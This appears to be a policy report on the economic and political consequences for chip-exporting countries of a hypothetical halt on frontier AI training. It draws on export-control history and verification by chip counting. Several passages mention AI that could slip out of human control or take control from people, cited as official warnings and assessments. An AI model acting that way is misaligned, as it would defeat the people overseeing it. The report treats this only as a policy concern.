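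Earlier long-term memory deals failed because customers could easily switch suppliers and demand lower prices, according to CNA's *Micron joins rivals pitching AI deals as cure for memory's boom-bust cycle*. Ben Barringer of the investment firm Quilter Cheviot warns in the article that the new contracts might also hold only while memory is scarce. He seems right about the largest customers. Samsung would not want to sue a customer it hoped to keep for another decade, and would probably let that customer take the same volume over a longer period.

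Memory makers have described the volumes, prices and deposits in their contracts, but the clauses that would apply if a government banned frontier training are not public. Under ordinary contract law, a customer can usually get out of a contract if performing it becomes illegal or practically impossible. A training-only halt would make it neither, because a data-centre owner could still buy the memory and use it for inference. The customer could argue that the ban had destroyed the contract's purpose, but courts rarely accept that argument when the goods are still useful.

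The solar industry offers a precedent. The German company SolarWorld had signed take-or-pay contracts to buy polysilicon from Hemlock, an American supplier, before Chinese government support for solar manufacturers helped push prices down. In 2016 an American court refused to release SolarWorld from the contracts and awarded Hemlock almost $800 million. SolarWorld filed for insolvency the following year. Amazon or Google could pay such a bill, but a small cloud company that had borrowed to buy its chips might not.

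The contracts would give less protection under the full treaty. If governments capped chip output, some deliveries could become illegal, which would probably free both sides from their obligations. The memory makers might then have to return the deposits.

### Which new factories could serve other markets

Many new plants are due to open in 2027 or 2028, when a halt imposed soon would reduce demand. The dates below for Micron come from its June earnings call, and those for Samsung's plant come from Mediafax's *Samsung avertizează că deficitul de cipuri AI se va agrava* (2026).

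| Plant | Planned start | Intended product | Use during a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Kumamoto (first plant) | Open since 2024 | Image sensors and car chips | Little change |
| TSMC and partners, Dresden | 2027 | Car and industrial chips | Little change |
| Samsung, Texas | 2027 | Chips for Tesla | Little change |
| Micron, Idaho | Mid-2027 and late 2028 | DRAM | Ordinary memory, at lower prices |
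| Micron, Tongluo (Taiwan) | Mid-2027 | Memory | Ordinary memory, at lower prices |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | 2027 | 2-nanometre processors | Harder to find customers |
| Micron, Singapore | First half of 2027 | HBM packaging | Few other uses |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | 2028 | HBM packaging | Few other uses |

TSMC's thirteen planned plants in Taiwan are split between the two groups, because some will make chips that phones and PCs can use and others will do advanced packaging.

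Memory plants are fairly flexible. Micron (2026) told analysts in June that phones, PCs, cars and industrial equipment bring in almost 40% of its revenue. It therefore has customers for ordinary DRAM if HBM orders fall. It would still need equipment for stacking HBM, which those customers do not use. The Singapore packaging plant would open at a particularly bad time if a halt began in January 2027.

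Packaging lines left idle by a halt might all be needed again by the second year. Suppose TSMC builds enough of them for the 59% growth in AI chip spending expected in 2027, and that without a halt spending would grow at the same rate in 2028. In the middle case, 39% of the lines would be idle in the first year, but second-year orders would exceed their total capacity. If inference only doubled each year, 61% would be idle in the first year and 27% in the second. Lines would therefore stay idle beyond the first year only if inference grew more slowly than in the middle case, though TSMC would lose money on idle lines in either case.

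Rapidus could suffer even though it has little AI business to lose. It needs customers who cannot get enough leading-edge capacity from TSMC, and a halt would leave TSMC with capacity to spare.

### Who would pay for the idle plants

Governments have committed a lot of money to plants that a halt would barely affect. Japan promised up to ¥1.2 trillion for TSMC's two Kumamoto plants, and Germany promised €5 billion for the one in Dresden. The Dutch programme to keep ASML in the Netherlands pays largely for housing, transport and training, which people would still use during a halt.

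Taxpayers are more exposed in Hokkaido and the United States. The Japanese government is Rapidus's main backer and has committed more than ¥1.7 trillion. SK Hynix's Indiana plant has an American grant of up to $458 million. Micron spent $19.6 billion on plant and equipment in the nine months to May 2026 and received $3.0 billion in government incentives, about 15% of the cost (Micron 2026).

South Korea plans to invest the most. In June 2026 the government announced three "megaprojects" in chips, data centres and physical AI, such as robots, worth at least $947 billion, according to Infobae (2026). That is about two-fifths of a year's GDP, although companies will spend it over many years. In late November the GS conglomerate began building a data-centre complex worth up to $90 billion as part of the plan. During a halt, data centres could run inference and new chip factories could make ordinary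 memory, but both would earn less than their investors had hoped.

For most of the HBM and packaging lines, the chipmakers' shareholders would bear the loss first. Take-or-pay contracts would pass some of it to American cloud companies and to Nvidia, which has its own multi-year commitments to buy memory. The chipmakers are also returning some of their cash to shareholders. Samsung has promised up to 110 trillion won ($82 billion) for 2026, and Micron intends eventually to return all its excess cash. A halt after those payments would leave the companies with less money to keep idle plants and their staff until orders returned.

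## How the Netherlands and Japan came to accept US chip export controls

The Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China at American request, and so far this has cost their companies little. China bought large numbers of the older machines that the rules still allowed, and when those purchases slowed, AI demand from other countries more than made up for the loss. The two governments gave up sales to one country while other customers were waiting to buy, whereas a halt would require them to accept fewer orders from all customers.

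### From one blocked sale to a licensing system

In 2019 the Dutch government stopped ASML from delivering its first EUV machine to China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes this as a last-minute decision made under heavy American pressure. According to *U.S. Allies' Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), American officials had reportedly shown Dutch leaders classified intelligence about the danger of letting China have the technology.

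On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. Five days later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes these rules, also restricted Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip plants.

ASML and Tokyo Electron could still sell China many machines that their American competitors could not. The trade lawyer Clete Willems told Congress that Dutch and Japanese companies had at first suggested the rule would help their Chinese business (WorldECR, *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*). American officials knew that their controls would lose their effect unless other countries joined. After months of talks, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in January 2023. They did not publish its terms, but the rules that followed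 show roughly what they agreed.

| Date | Government | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | EUV machines for China |
| October 2022 | United States | Advanced AI chips, chipmaking machines and technical help for China |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | The most advanced immersion DUV machines and some deposition machines |
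| October 2023 | United States | Some older immersion DUV machines, for a few advanced Chinese plants |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | ASML's older NXT:1970i and 1980i immersion machines |
| December 2024 | United States | Foreign-made chipmaking equipment containing any American chip |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Some measuring and inspection equipment |
| April 2025 | Japan | More than a dozen further chip-related items |

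DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines are the generation before EUV. Immersion DUV machines use a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Chinese engineers have used these machines to make fairly advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors, by exposing each wafer several times. This method costs more and yields fewer working chips.

### Why the two governments agreed

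Dutch officials came to share the American worry about China's armed forces. In October 2020 the Dutch defence ministry concluded in an internal memo that further exports would make it more likely that a NATO country would one day face advanced weapons built with the technology. Ministers gave a similar reason in public. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) justifies the first order on national security grounds and says the country's leading position gives it extra responsibility.

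The memo also shows how much the alliance mattered, calling the United States "our most important strategic security partner" and noting its "emphatic appeal" not to sell EUV machines to China. Japan depends on American protection even more directly, since it hosts large American forces and has China and North Korea as neighbours.

American law gave both governments another reason to act. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States claims control over goods made abroad if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or of equipment that is itself such a product. Suppose a Dutch company sells a Dutch-made machine to a plant in Shanghai, and the machine contains a control chip made in Taiwan on American equipment. Under the December 2024 version of the rule, that chip counts as American, so the sale can need a licence from Washington. Allen and Goldston conclude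 that the rule treats practically every chip in the world as American. A company that ignored the rule would risk losing its American suppliers, and ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego.

A government could keep some of that control by adopting its own rules. In October 2023 the United States began to restrict some of ASML's older immersion machines. When the Dutch added the NXT:1970i and 1980i to their own list in September 2024, ASML applied for those licences to The Hague instead of Washington (ASML's *STATEMENT REGARDING DUTCH GOVERNMENT'S UPDATED EXPORT LICENSE REQUIREMENT* gives the legal basis).

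Both countries kept their rules narrow. The Dutch order names no target country but requires a licence for exports to any destination outside the European Union, and officials decide each application separately. Japan used a trade law from 1949. According to a Reuters report that Allen and Goldston cite, Japan did not presume it would refuse licence applications, whereas American officials normally refuse applications to sell restricted chips to China.

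Kevin Wolf, a former American export-control official, listed other gaps for the Senate in February 2023. Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help advanced Chinese plants, neither government had blacklisted Chinese chipmakers, and neither had restricted sales to Chinese companies that build chipmaking machines.

Companies also had time to prepare. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their controls in March 2023, but Japan's took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese chipmakers stocked up in the meantime. In June and July 2023, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment, most of it from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

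### What ASML and Tokyo Electron obtained

ASML wanted clear limits and predictable licences, and largely got them. On the day of the Dutch announcement in March 2023, it told investors that it expected no material effect on its results. ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) interprets "most advanced" to mean the NXT:2000i and later models, and the final order used the same threshold. Chinese factories making simpler chips could keep buying earlier models.

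The Dutch government began granting licences in September 2023, and according to Tech Monitor it expected another 20 applications in 2024. But around the end of 2023 it partly revoked a licence for two of ASML's advanced models. ASML said the revocation affected a small number of Chinese customers and would not noticeably change its results for the year.

The most valuable concession was probably on servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that American toolmakers may not maintain machines in advanced Chinese plants, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still may. Allen and Goldston mention an allegation that the Dutch government had declined to renew ASML's servicing licence. If it did, the refusal must have been partial or temporary, because ChinaTalk reported more than a year later that ASML could still do this work.

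Tokyo Electron's private requests are unknown, but it obtained similar terms: the controls applied to a list of specific products, exports of those products could still be licensed, and the company could keep servicing its machines.

### What the controls cost

ASML's sales to China more than tripled in the two years after the American rules of 2022.

| Year | ASML's total sales | China's share | Sales to China | Sales elsewhere | China's share at Tokyo Electron |
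|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €21.2bn | 14% | €2.9bn | €18.3bn | about 24% |
| 2023 | €27.6bn | 26% | €7.3bn | €20.3bn | about 44% |
| 2024 | €28.3bn | 36% | €10.2bn | €18.1bn | about 42% |
| 2025 | €32.7bn | 29% | €9.5bn | €23.2bn | 34% |
| 2026 | €44.5bn (forecast) | 20% (forecast) | €8.9bn | €35.6bn | 27% (January–March) |

All of Tokyo Electron's figures except the last are for financial years that begin in April. The earlier shares come from the two companies' annual accounts. ASML's last two come from Zhang (2026), *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives 33% for 2025, which is probably China's share of machine sales alone.

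Between 2022 and 2024, China accounted for all of ASML's growth, while sales to the rest of the world fell slightly. Some Chinese customers were building ordinary factories for car and appliance chips. Others were buying ahead of further controls. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC, for example, stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

AI demand then became the main source of growth. In the table, ASML's annual sales to China fall by €1.3 billion from 2024 to 2026, while its sales elsewhere rise by €17.5 billion. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales also fell, from half in the spring quarter of 2024 to 27% at the start of 2026, yet the company was forecasting record sales for the year.

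These totals leave out what the companies would have sold without any controls. If China had bought ten EUV machines a year (an invented number) at about €240 million each, those sales would have been worth €2.4 billion a year. But ASML has often been unable to build machines as fast as customers order them, so many of those ten would have come out of deliveries to TSMC, Samsung or SK Hynix, and refusing Chinese orders mostly changed which customers received the machines.

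The larger cost may come later, from Chinese competitors. Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’* relays a Nikkei Asia report that the five largest Japanese equipment makers sold ¥1.47 trillion of goods in China in the year to March 2026, down 10 to 12% from the year before. It was their first decline. Nikkei blamed Beijing's support for its own industry. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, blames the Japanese controls, an explanation that supports the Chinese government's case against them. Beijing was subsidising chipmaking long before 2022, so the controls probably sped up an existing policy.

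China is still far from replacing ASML. According to the Russian technology site CNews, Chinese manufacturers planned to build five DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Chinese plants already run more than 300 DUV machines from ASML.

### Washington's demands over older machines and servicing

As early as April 2024, American officials asked the Dutch to stop ASML from servicing its machines in China. Under Donald Trump's second administration, the Commerce Department made no substantial change to its chip controls, and Congress took up the matter instead.

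The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would ban all sales of immersion DUV machines to China. It would also restrict servicing and spare parts at plants owned by five Chinese companies, including Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules, with up to 90 more under the Senate version, before the United States applied its own law to Dutch and Japanese machines.

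An amendment removed a China-wide ban on cryogenic etching machines, which Tokyo Electron and Lam Research both make. That left DUV lithography as the only equipment banned for the whole country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The sales ban would therefore mostly affect ASML, though the servicing rules would also affect Tokyo Electron.

Restricting servicing is more effective than restricting sales of new machines. Chinese chipmakers already have a stock of machines, but without maintenance their output of working chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months.

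ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. ASML's service revenue in China is estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, much less than the loss he describes, so his figure must include lost machine sales. That is reasonable, because few customers would buy a machine that no one is allowed to repair. At most, ASML could lose its entire Chinese business, about 20% of sales. Dassen also argues that the ban would speed up China's development of competing technology.

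The Dutch response has been much more public than in 2023. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, lobbied in Washington in June 2026. In November the Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), and the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that he was trying to stop it from passing. In early December members of the Dutch parliament wrote to American lawmakers, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) describes the letter as an unusually coordinated intervention. Meanwhile, the prime minister, Rob Jetten, looked for support in Europe.

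The Dutch government still accepts that some sales to China are dangerous, but it wants to keep deciding case by case. It has objected most strongly to the deadline and to American enforcement on Dutch territory. ASML's potential losses matter too, and Dutch ministers had never before faced a bill that threatened both the company's revenue and their control over licences.

### Chinese retaliation

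China's direct response to the chip controls has been milder than its threats. Tan Jian, its ambassador to the Netherlands, warned that China "won't just swallow this". Three days after the Dutch published their order in 2023, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It cited national security and named no country. The rule made supplies less certain for European and Japanese buyers, but ASML still sold more to China that year than ever before.

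Two measures China took against Japan in 2026 probably have a cause other than chip controls, although they look like retaliation for them. In June the Chinese commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) to 20 Japanese organisations and put another 20 on a watch list. *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (闫, 2026) gives the official reason as Japan's "re-militarization". In September China began to demand deposits of up to 99.2% on Japanese dichlorosilane, a chipmaking chemical that Shin-Etsu exports. China accused the exporters of selling too cheaply and harming Chinese industry, according to *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026). Jiji Press' *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures* links the deposits to a wider campaign that followed Prime Minister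 Sanae Takaichi's remarks about a possible war over Taiwan.

Under Chinese decrees of 2026, a foreign company that drops a contract because another country's sanctions require it can face severe punishment in China. If the MATCH Act became law, the servicing dispute might force ASML to break either American or Chinese rules.

### South Korea and Taiwan under the same controls

South Korea had more to lose in China and moved more cautiously. About 60% of its chip exports were going to China and Hong Kong when the American rules came out, according to Wonho Yeon's essay in Allen's *The Post-October 7 World* (2023). Samsung and SK Hynix also made memory in Chinese factories, so the controls threatened their own plants as well as their customers. In 2021, American pressure had already kept SK Hynix from installing EUV machines in China.

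The United States gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC a one-year exemption that let their Chinese plants keep using American equipment and technicians. It later made the exemption open-ended, then replaced it in 2025 with licences that the companies must renew every year. Yeon had warned that the plants might have to close within three to five years if they could not upgrade. The licences keep the plants running, but the US government still decides whether they can stay open.

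South Korea did not adopt controls equivalent to the Dutch and Japanese ones in 2023. In December 2024 the United States extended its law to Korean chipmaking equipment and HBM, even when companies ship them to China directly from South Korea. Allen and Goldston note that South Korea might gain an exemption by adopting equivalent rules. The cost to the memory makers was again limited, because customers outside China soon wanted more HBM than these companies could produce.

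Taiwan needed less persuasion because it regards China as a military threat. It already restricted what its citizens and companies could do for Chinese chipmakers. Allen and Goldston describe it as a partial exception among American allies because some of its controls on advanced chips apply to China as a whole. TSMC and Samsung both stopped supplying Huawei, one of TSMC's largest customers, in 2020, when the Foreign Direct Product Rule made those sales illegal without an American licence.

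All four economies gave up some business in China. The Netherlands and Japan kept more control over the details because they wrote their own rules, while South Korea relied on exemptions that the United States could withdraw.

### How far the precedent applies to a halt

The export controls are good evidence that a security argument can outweigh lost sales. The Dutch government blocked an EUV sale in 2019, when it had no assurance that Chinese purchases of older machines or an AI boom would make up for the lost revenue. It then extended its controls three times in under two years. If American officials had equally persuasive evidence that frontier training was dangerous, they would have a reasonable chance of getting the Dutch and Japanese governments to listen.

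A halt would cost much more, however. In the earlier middle estimate, ASML loses €12.9 billion of orders in the first year, nearly one and a half times what it expects to sell in China in 2026. ASML could not sell the machines to other customers instead, because the halt would slow expansion at all of its largest customers. The Dutch government's acceptance of the 2023 controls is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a loss this large. The MATCH Act, which ASML expects to cost it roughly half as much, is a better test, and the Dutch government is trying to stop it.

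In 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers first, which gave them a reason to want their foreign competitors under the same rules. A halt would instead hurt American AI companies, Nvidia and the cloud firms most, so Washington might be a less eager advocate, though perhaps a more convincing one. Dutch critics complain that the United States lets Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds while demanding that ASML give up sales of older machines. They could hardly make that complaint if American laboratories had stopped training.

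The Foreign Direct Product Rule would be of little use for a training-only halt. It lets the US block ASML's deliveries but not compel TSMC to order machines. ASML would lose orders as soon as the companies its customers supply stopped training, whether or not the Dutch government had signed any agreement.

The full treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would restrict the exporters more, because Washington or Beijing could block any sale of a chipmaking machine. The Dutch already have most of the legal powers they would need to comply. Their licensing rules cover exports to every country outside the European Union, and European law lets member states add controls for reasons of public security. But ministers who object to Washington overruling their licence decisions would presumably object at least as much to giving Beijing a veto.

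## Whether the four governments would resist, accept or ask for payment

If the United States and China jointly asked for a training-only halt, all four governments would probably join, though South Korea and Taiwan would want something in return. Nobody has asked them yet, and even Dario Amodei, whose September essay started the debate about slowing down, does not want a halt. When he postponed Anthropic's next model in November, he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, according to 世界新聞網's *放慢AI發展腳步 Anthropic延後最新模型訓練*.

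### What each response would look like

A government could resist by refusing to sign, by signing and then keeping inspectors out of its chip plants, or by inviting laboratories to train models on its territory. Scher and colleagues expect that an agreement between the United States and China alone would last only until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. They therefore suggest economic sanctions if benefits don't persuade a country to join.

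A government that accepted would sign the agreement as offered, require its chipmakers to report every AI chip they produced, and not compensate them for lost orders. The Netherlands and Japan did roughly this with the export controls of 2023.

A government that wanted payment could ask for it in several forms:

| Form of payment | What it could mean | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Grants for idle HBM and packaging lines | Governments in the agreement |
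| Purchase guarantees | Cloud companies promise to buy memory at a minimum price | Memory buyers |
| Market access | Lower American tariffs, or an end to the MATCH Act | The United States |
| Security commitments | Faster arms deliveries, or a promise to keep troops in place | The United States |

Full compensation in cash is unlikely. The middle estimates of first-year losses total about $130 billion, of which $80 billion is South Korea's. But $67 billion of the Korean loss comes from lower memory prices, which would save memory buyers the same amount. Those buyers, many of them American cloud companies, could give back half of the saving through higher contract prices and still pay less for memory than they had planned.

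### How much weight the companies carry at home

In November 2026 South Korea earned ten times as much from chips as from cars, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026). The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, responded to the record month by promising to develop other sources of growth.

The companies matter to voters mainly through savings and taxes. At the end of 2025, TSMC made up around 40% of the Taiwanese stock market by value, and Samsung and SK Hynix made up about a third of the Korean one. About five million people, roughly one South Korean in ten, owned Samsung shares at the end of 2024, and the national pension fund holds more than 7% of both Samsung and SK Hynix. Taiwan's government owns about 6% of TSMC. TSMC's income tax for 2024 equalled about 6% of all Taiwanese tax revenue, although some of that tax went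 to other countries. Samsung paid no Korean corporate tax for 2023 because it made a loss at home.

The big chip companies employ only a small share of their countries' workers. Samsung and SK Hynix together account for about 0.5% of jobs in South Korea, TSMC for less than 1% in Taiwan and ASML for about 0.2% in the Netherlands. A halt would therefore anger shareholders and finance ministers long before it led to mass protests by laid-off workers.

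Tokyo Electron matters less to Japan than TSMC does to Taiwan, but Japanese ministers watch AI shares closely. The Nikkei fell by more than 5% on 6 November 2026, when investors feared a pullback in AI spending after the American midterm elections. A Japanese official warned that tax revenue could fall if shares kept sliding, according to The Standard's *Japan to tap proceeds from BOJ asset sales* (2026). Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said the government would keep investing in strategic industries, partly with money from the central bank's sales of share funds.

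### Two wins and a defeat

ASML influenced the Dutch government in early 2024. A party that wanted much less immigration had just won the election, and parliament had voted to cut a tax break for skilled foreign workers, on whom ASML relies heavily. Its chief executive, Peter Wennink, warned that the company would grow elsewhere if it could not bring them to the Netherlands.

In March the newspaper De Telegraaf revealed that ministers were working on a secret plan, code-named Beethoven, to keep ASML in the country. Later that month the government announced €2.5 billion for housing, transport, education and the electricity grid around Eindhoven, and said it expected ASML to keep its headquarters in the Netherlands. In April ASML and Eindhoven signed a letter of intent for a new site with room for 20,000 employees. A later government reversed part of the cut to the tax break.

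ASML won quickly because it was about to expand and could choose where to build. In a halt it would have much less leverage, because it could hardly threaten to expand abroad once it had stopped expanding.

In December 2022 South Korea's National Assembly raised the tax credit for large companies' chip investments from 6% to 8%, far less than the industry wanted, because the finance ministry feared losing revenue. After chipmakers and the ruling party complained, President Yoon Suk-yeol told the ministry to reconsider. Within days it proposed 15%, which the Assembly approved in March 2023 with opposition votes. Two years later the Assembly raised the rate to 20%. Together, the increases raised the credit on a plant costing 10 trillion won from 0.6 trillion won to 2 trillion.

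The same companies lost a dispute over working hours. South Korean law limits the working week to 52 hours. Chipmakers, whose Taiwanese and American competitors face looser rules, wanted an exemption for research staff. Unions objected, and the Democratic Party sided with them. In January 2026 the Assembly passed a special law to support the chip industry but left out the exemption. The companies got only a smaller concession from the labour ministry, which had made it easier to approve longer hours for six months at a time.

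Chipmakers have done well when they asked for public money and no organised group opposed them. They have done worse against unions and, over ASML's machines for China, against Washington. That record suggests they could persuade their governments to seek compensation for a halt, but probably not to refuse one that the United States wanted.

### What the governments have said since July 2026

Most official statements have been about making AI safer. Few have been about slowing it down, and almost none about stopping training.

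| | On safety | On slowing down | On a halt or ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | Safety should advance with the technology | South Korea cannot afford it | No statement found |
| Taipei | Risk rules due within two years | Will watch the effect on profits | No statement found |
| The Hague | Wants stricter rules and may set up a safety institute | No statement found | Reportedly against banning superintelligent AI |
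| Tokyo | Loss of control is a security problem | No statement found | No statement found |

The clearest refusal to slow down came from South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, four days after Amodei's first essay. Referring to South Korea's own models, he wrote that "we cannot afford to slow down the pace of AI development", according to The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026). He said that adjusting the pace was an entirely different matter for a country already ahead, which leaves room for an American slowdown. Bae's stated reason was the need to catch up, but Bloomberg's report, relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, connected his position with the money South Korea earns from AI chips.

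Some Koreans would welcome a slowdown elsewhere. Lee Seong-yeop, a professor at Korea University, told iNews24 (*美서 불붙인 'AI 감속론'*, 2026) that it could help Korean developers narrow the gap but might also reduce demand for HBM. His colleague Choi Byung-ho expected demand for memory to rise instead, because safety research also needs a lot of computing. The Korea Times editorial *Seoul must weigh in on AI risks* (2026) urged the government to take the warnings more seriously.

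Reporters asked Taiwan's cabinet whether a slowdown would hurt suppliers' profits and tax revenue. Its spokeswoman, Lee Hui-chih, replied on 17 September that the premier regards computing power as national power and that the government would keep watching the effect on profits (聯合新聞網). An economy ministry official added that chip companies still saw strong demand. Neither said whether Taiwan would support or oppose a slowdown. A commentator in 聯合新聞網 went further than any official, arguing that Taiwan should register high-risk computing and join cross-border rules that inspectors can verify.

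Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten responded to the September warnings by asking for international rules. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026) reports that he wanted a group of European countries to move faster. He did not expect the United States or China to join, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland*.

On 26 October the Dutch state secretary for the digital economy, Willemijn Aerdts, answered parliamentary questions about an Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could wipe out humanity (*Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico's*, 2026). The same day, Cedar News' *Kabinet ziet niets in verbod op superintelligente AI* (2026) reported that the cabinet saw no merit in banning superintelligent AI. None of the four governments has come closer to rejecting a halt, but the report gives little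 detail, and a ban on superintelligence is a different measure from a cap on the size of training runs. In November the cabinet adopted an AI strategy that aims to keep Dutch access to the best AI technology (Rijksoverheid, *Kabinet kiest voor AI die Nederland vooruithelpt*, 2026).

An older Dutch statement suggests that such refusals are weak evidence of what a government will do. In June 2023 Mark Rutte, then prime minister, rejected a "pause button" for AI and said that nobody can stop progress or should want to (Hart van Nederland's *Rutte ziet niks in pauzeren ontwikkeling AI* (2023)). Two weeks later his government published its order restricting ASML's exports.

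Takaichi has been the most explicit about the danger. On 9 November she told an international meeting hosted by France that loss of control over advanced AI was a security challenge that countries had to face together. Yet Japan did not sign the meeting's final document, the Paris Call. Her chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said it was too early to favour a particular approach, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及*.

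The Paris Call is far milder than a halt. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), governments and companies promised common evaluations, better reporting of incidents and clearer liability, and developers promised to build ways to interrupt their models. The Dutch government took part in the meeting, but South Korea and Taiwan are not on the list of participating governments.

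### What inspectors would need from each country

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares chips with nuclear supplies. Each item that the main nuclear export group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three. Inspectors would therefore have few factories to watch, but no alternative if one refused them entry.

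A small leak of chips would be enough to exceed the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The world added about 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If 1% of them went missing, those 100,000 chips, running at a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, would reach the ceiling in about seven hours and a hundred times that amount in a month.

Taiwan has the most power over this count. Nearly every AI processor with HBM goes through advanced packaging, mostly in Taiwan, so inspectors at TSMC could count most new chips without South Korea's help. Korean records could then be used to check the total. Suppose TSMC reported a million processors with eight HBM stacks each, but the memory makers had shipped 8.4 million stacks. The other 400,000 stacks would be enough for 50,000 unreported processors, though they might instead have been lost in faulty packages. Dutch and Japanese records would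 show where new plants could open, but not how many chips those plants made.

South Korea would thus lose the most money, while Taiwan would have the most to bargain with.

### Whether they could make anyone pay

Refusing to cooperate would not bring back the lost orders, and it could cost the exporters more. In the middle estimate, TSMC keeps $53 billion of AI sales. A refusal would put those sales at risk if members of the agreement bought only chips that inspectors had counted.

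The buyers could not hold out for long either, because they cannot get most of their chips elsewhere. Neither side could easily withstand a complete break, so delay is a more believable threat than refusal. A government could spend months negotiating which rooms inspectors may enter and how to protect customers' designs.

All four also depend on the United States for their defence. In 2025 South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in America and Japan promised $550 billion, in return for lower tariffs. These deals suggest that the allies would struggle to set the price of their cooperation. But Washington could compensate both countries cheaply, and without asking Congress for money, by releasing them from part of the investment they still owe.

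The incentives usually offered in proposals for AI agreements suit other countries better than these four. Belfield would reward members with access to advanced chips, and Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure. Access to chips is a weak reward for Taiwan, which makes them, and security is a stronger one.

The four governments' dependence on America would probably decide whether they joined a halt, and their factories would help them get better terms. This assumes that Washington wants the halt, but in September Donald Trump called concerns about AI safety a hoax. If he stayed opposed and European countries led the effort, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would almost certainly stay out.

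### What to expect from each

The odds below are rough judgements. They apply if the United States and China ask together, the limit on training is close to the size of today's largest runs, and chip output is not capped.

| | Resist | Accept the terms offered | Join in return for payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 15% | 20% | 65% |
| Taiwan | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| Netherlands | 10% | 50% | 40% |
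| Japan | 5% | 60% | 35% |

**South Korea** would probably ask for purchase guarantees for memory and relief from its investment promises. Its answer would depend heavily on where the limit was set. If it were near today's frontier, Korean developers could keep catching up while the leaders paused, which is close to what Bae wants. The draft treaty's limit would stop them. A model that uses 30 billion parameters for each token and trains on 10 trillion tokens needs 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, which is nearly twice that limit. President Lee Jae Myung wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, so the chance that it would resist the treaty's limit might be a third or more.

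**Taiwan** would care more about its safety than about TSMC's lost sales, and it would want to know who inspects its factories. Scher and colleagues propose letting the United States and China each verify compliance independently. Any Taiwanese government would find it hard to admit Chinese inspectors to TSMC, and this would be the most likely reason for it to refuse. Taiwan would also worry that a deal between Washington and Beijing might include concessions about its future. It would most likely ask for arms, a public American commitment and inspectors from other countries.

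**The Netherlands** might settle for the United States dropping the MATCH Act, since that would spare ASML a large loss and cost the American government nothing. Jetten would also have some protection from political criticism. Nieuws.nl's *Dassen krijgt bij Bontenbal steun voor regels voor AI* reports that the Christian Democrat leader, Henri Bontenbal, supported a proposal for a safety institute from Laurens Dassen of the pro-European party Volt.

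The Dutch response would depend heavily on the country's security services, which judged in December 2024 that AI able to take control from people was not yet a threat to national security. After the Hugging Face attack, a senator from the Party for the Animals asked the government whether it had revised that view (Nicolaï, 2026). A new assessment that such AI is a threat could make ministers more willing to accept a halt, much as the defence ministry's warnings about China supported the restrictions on ASML.

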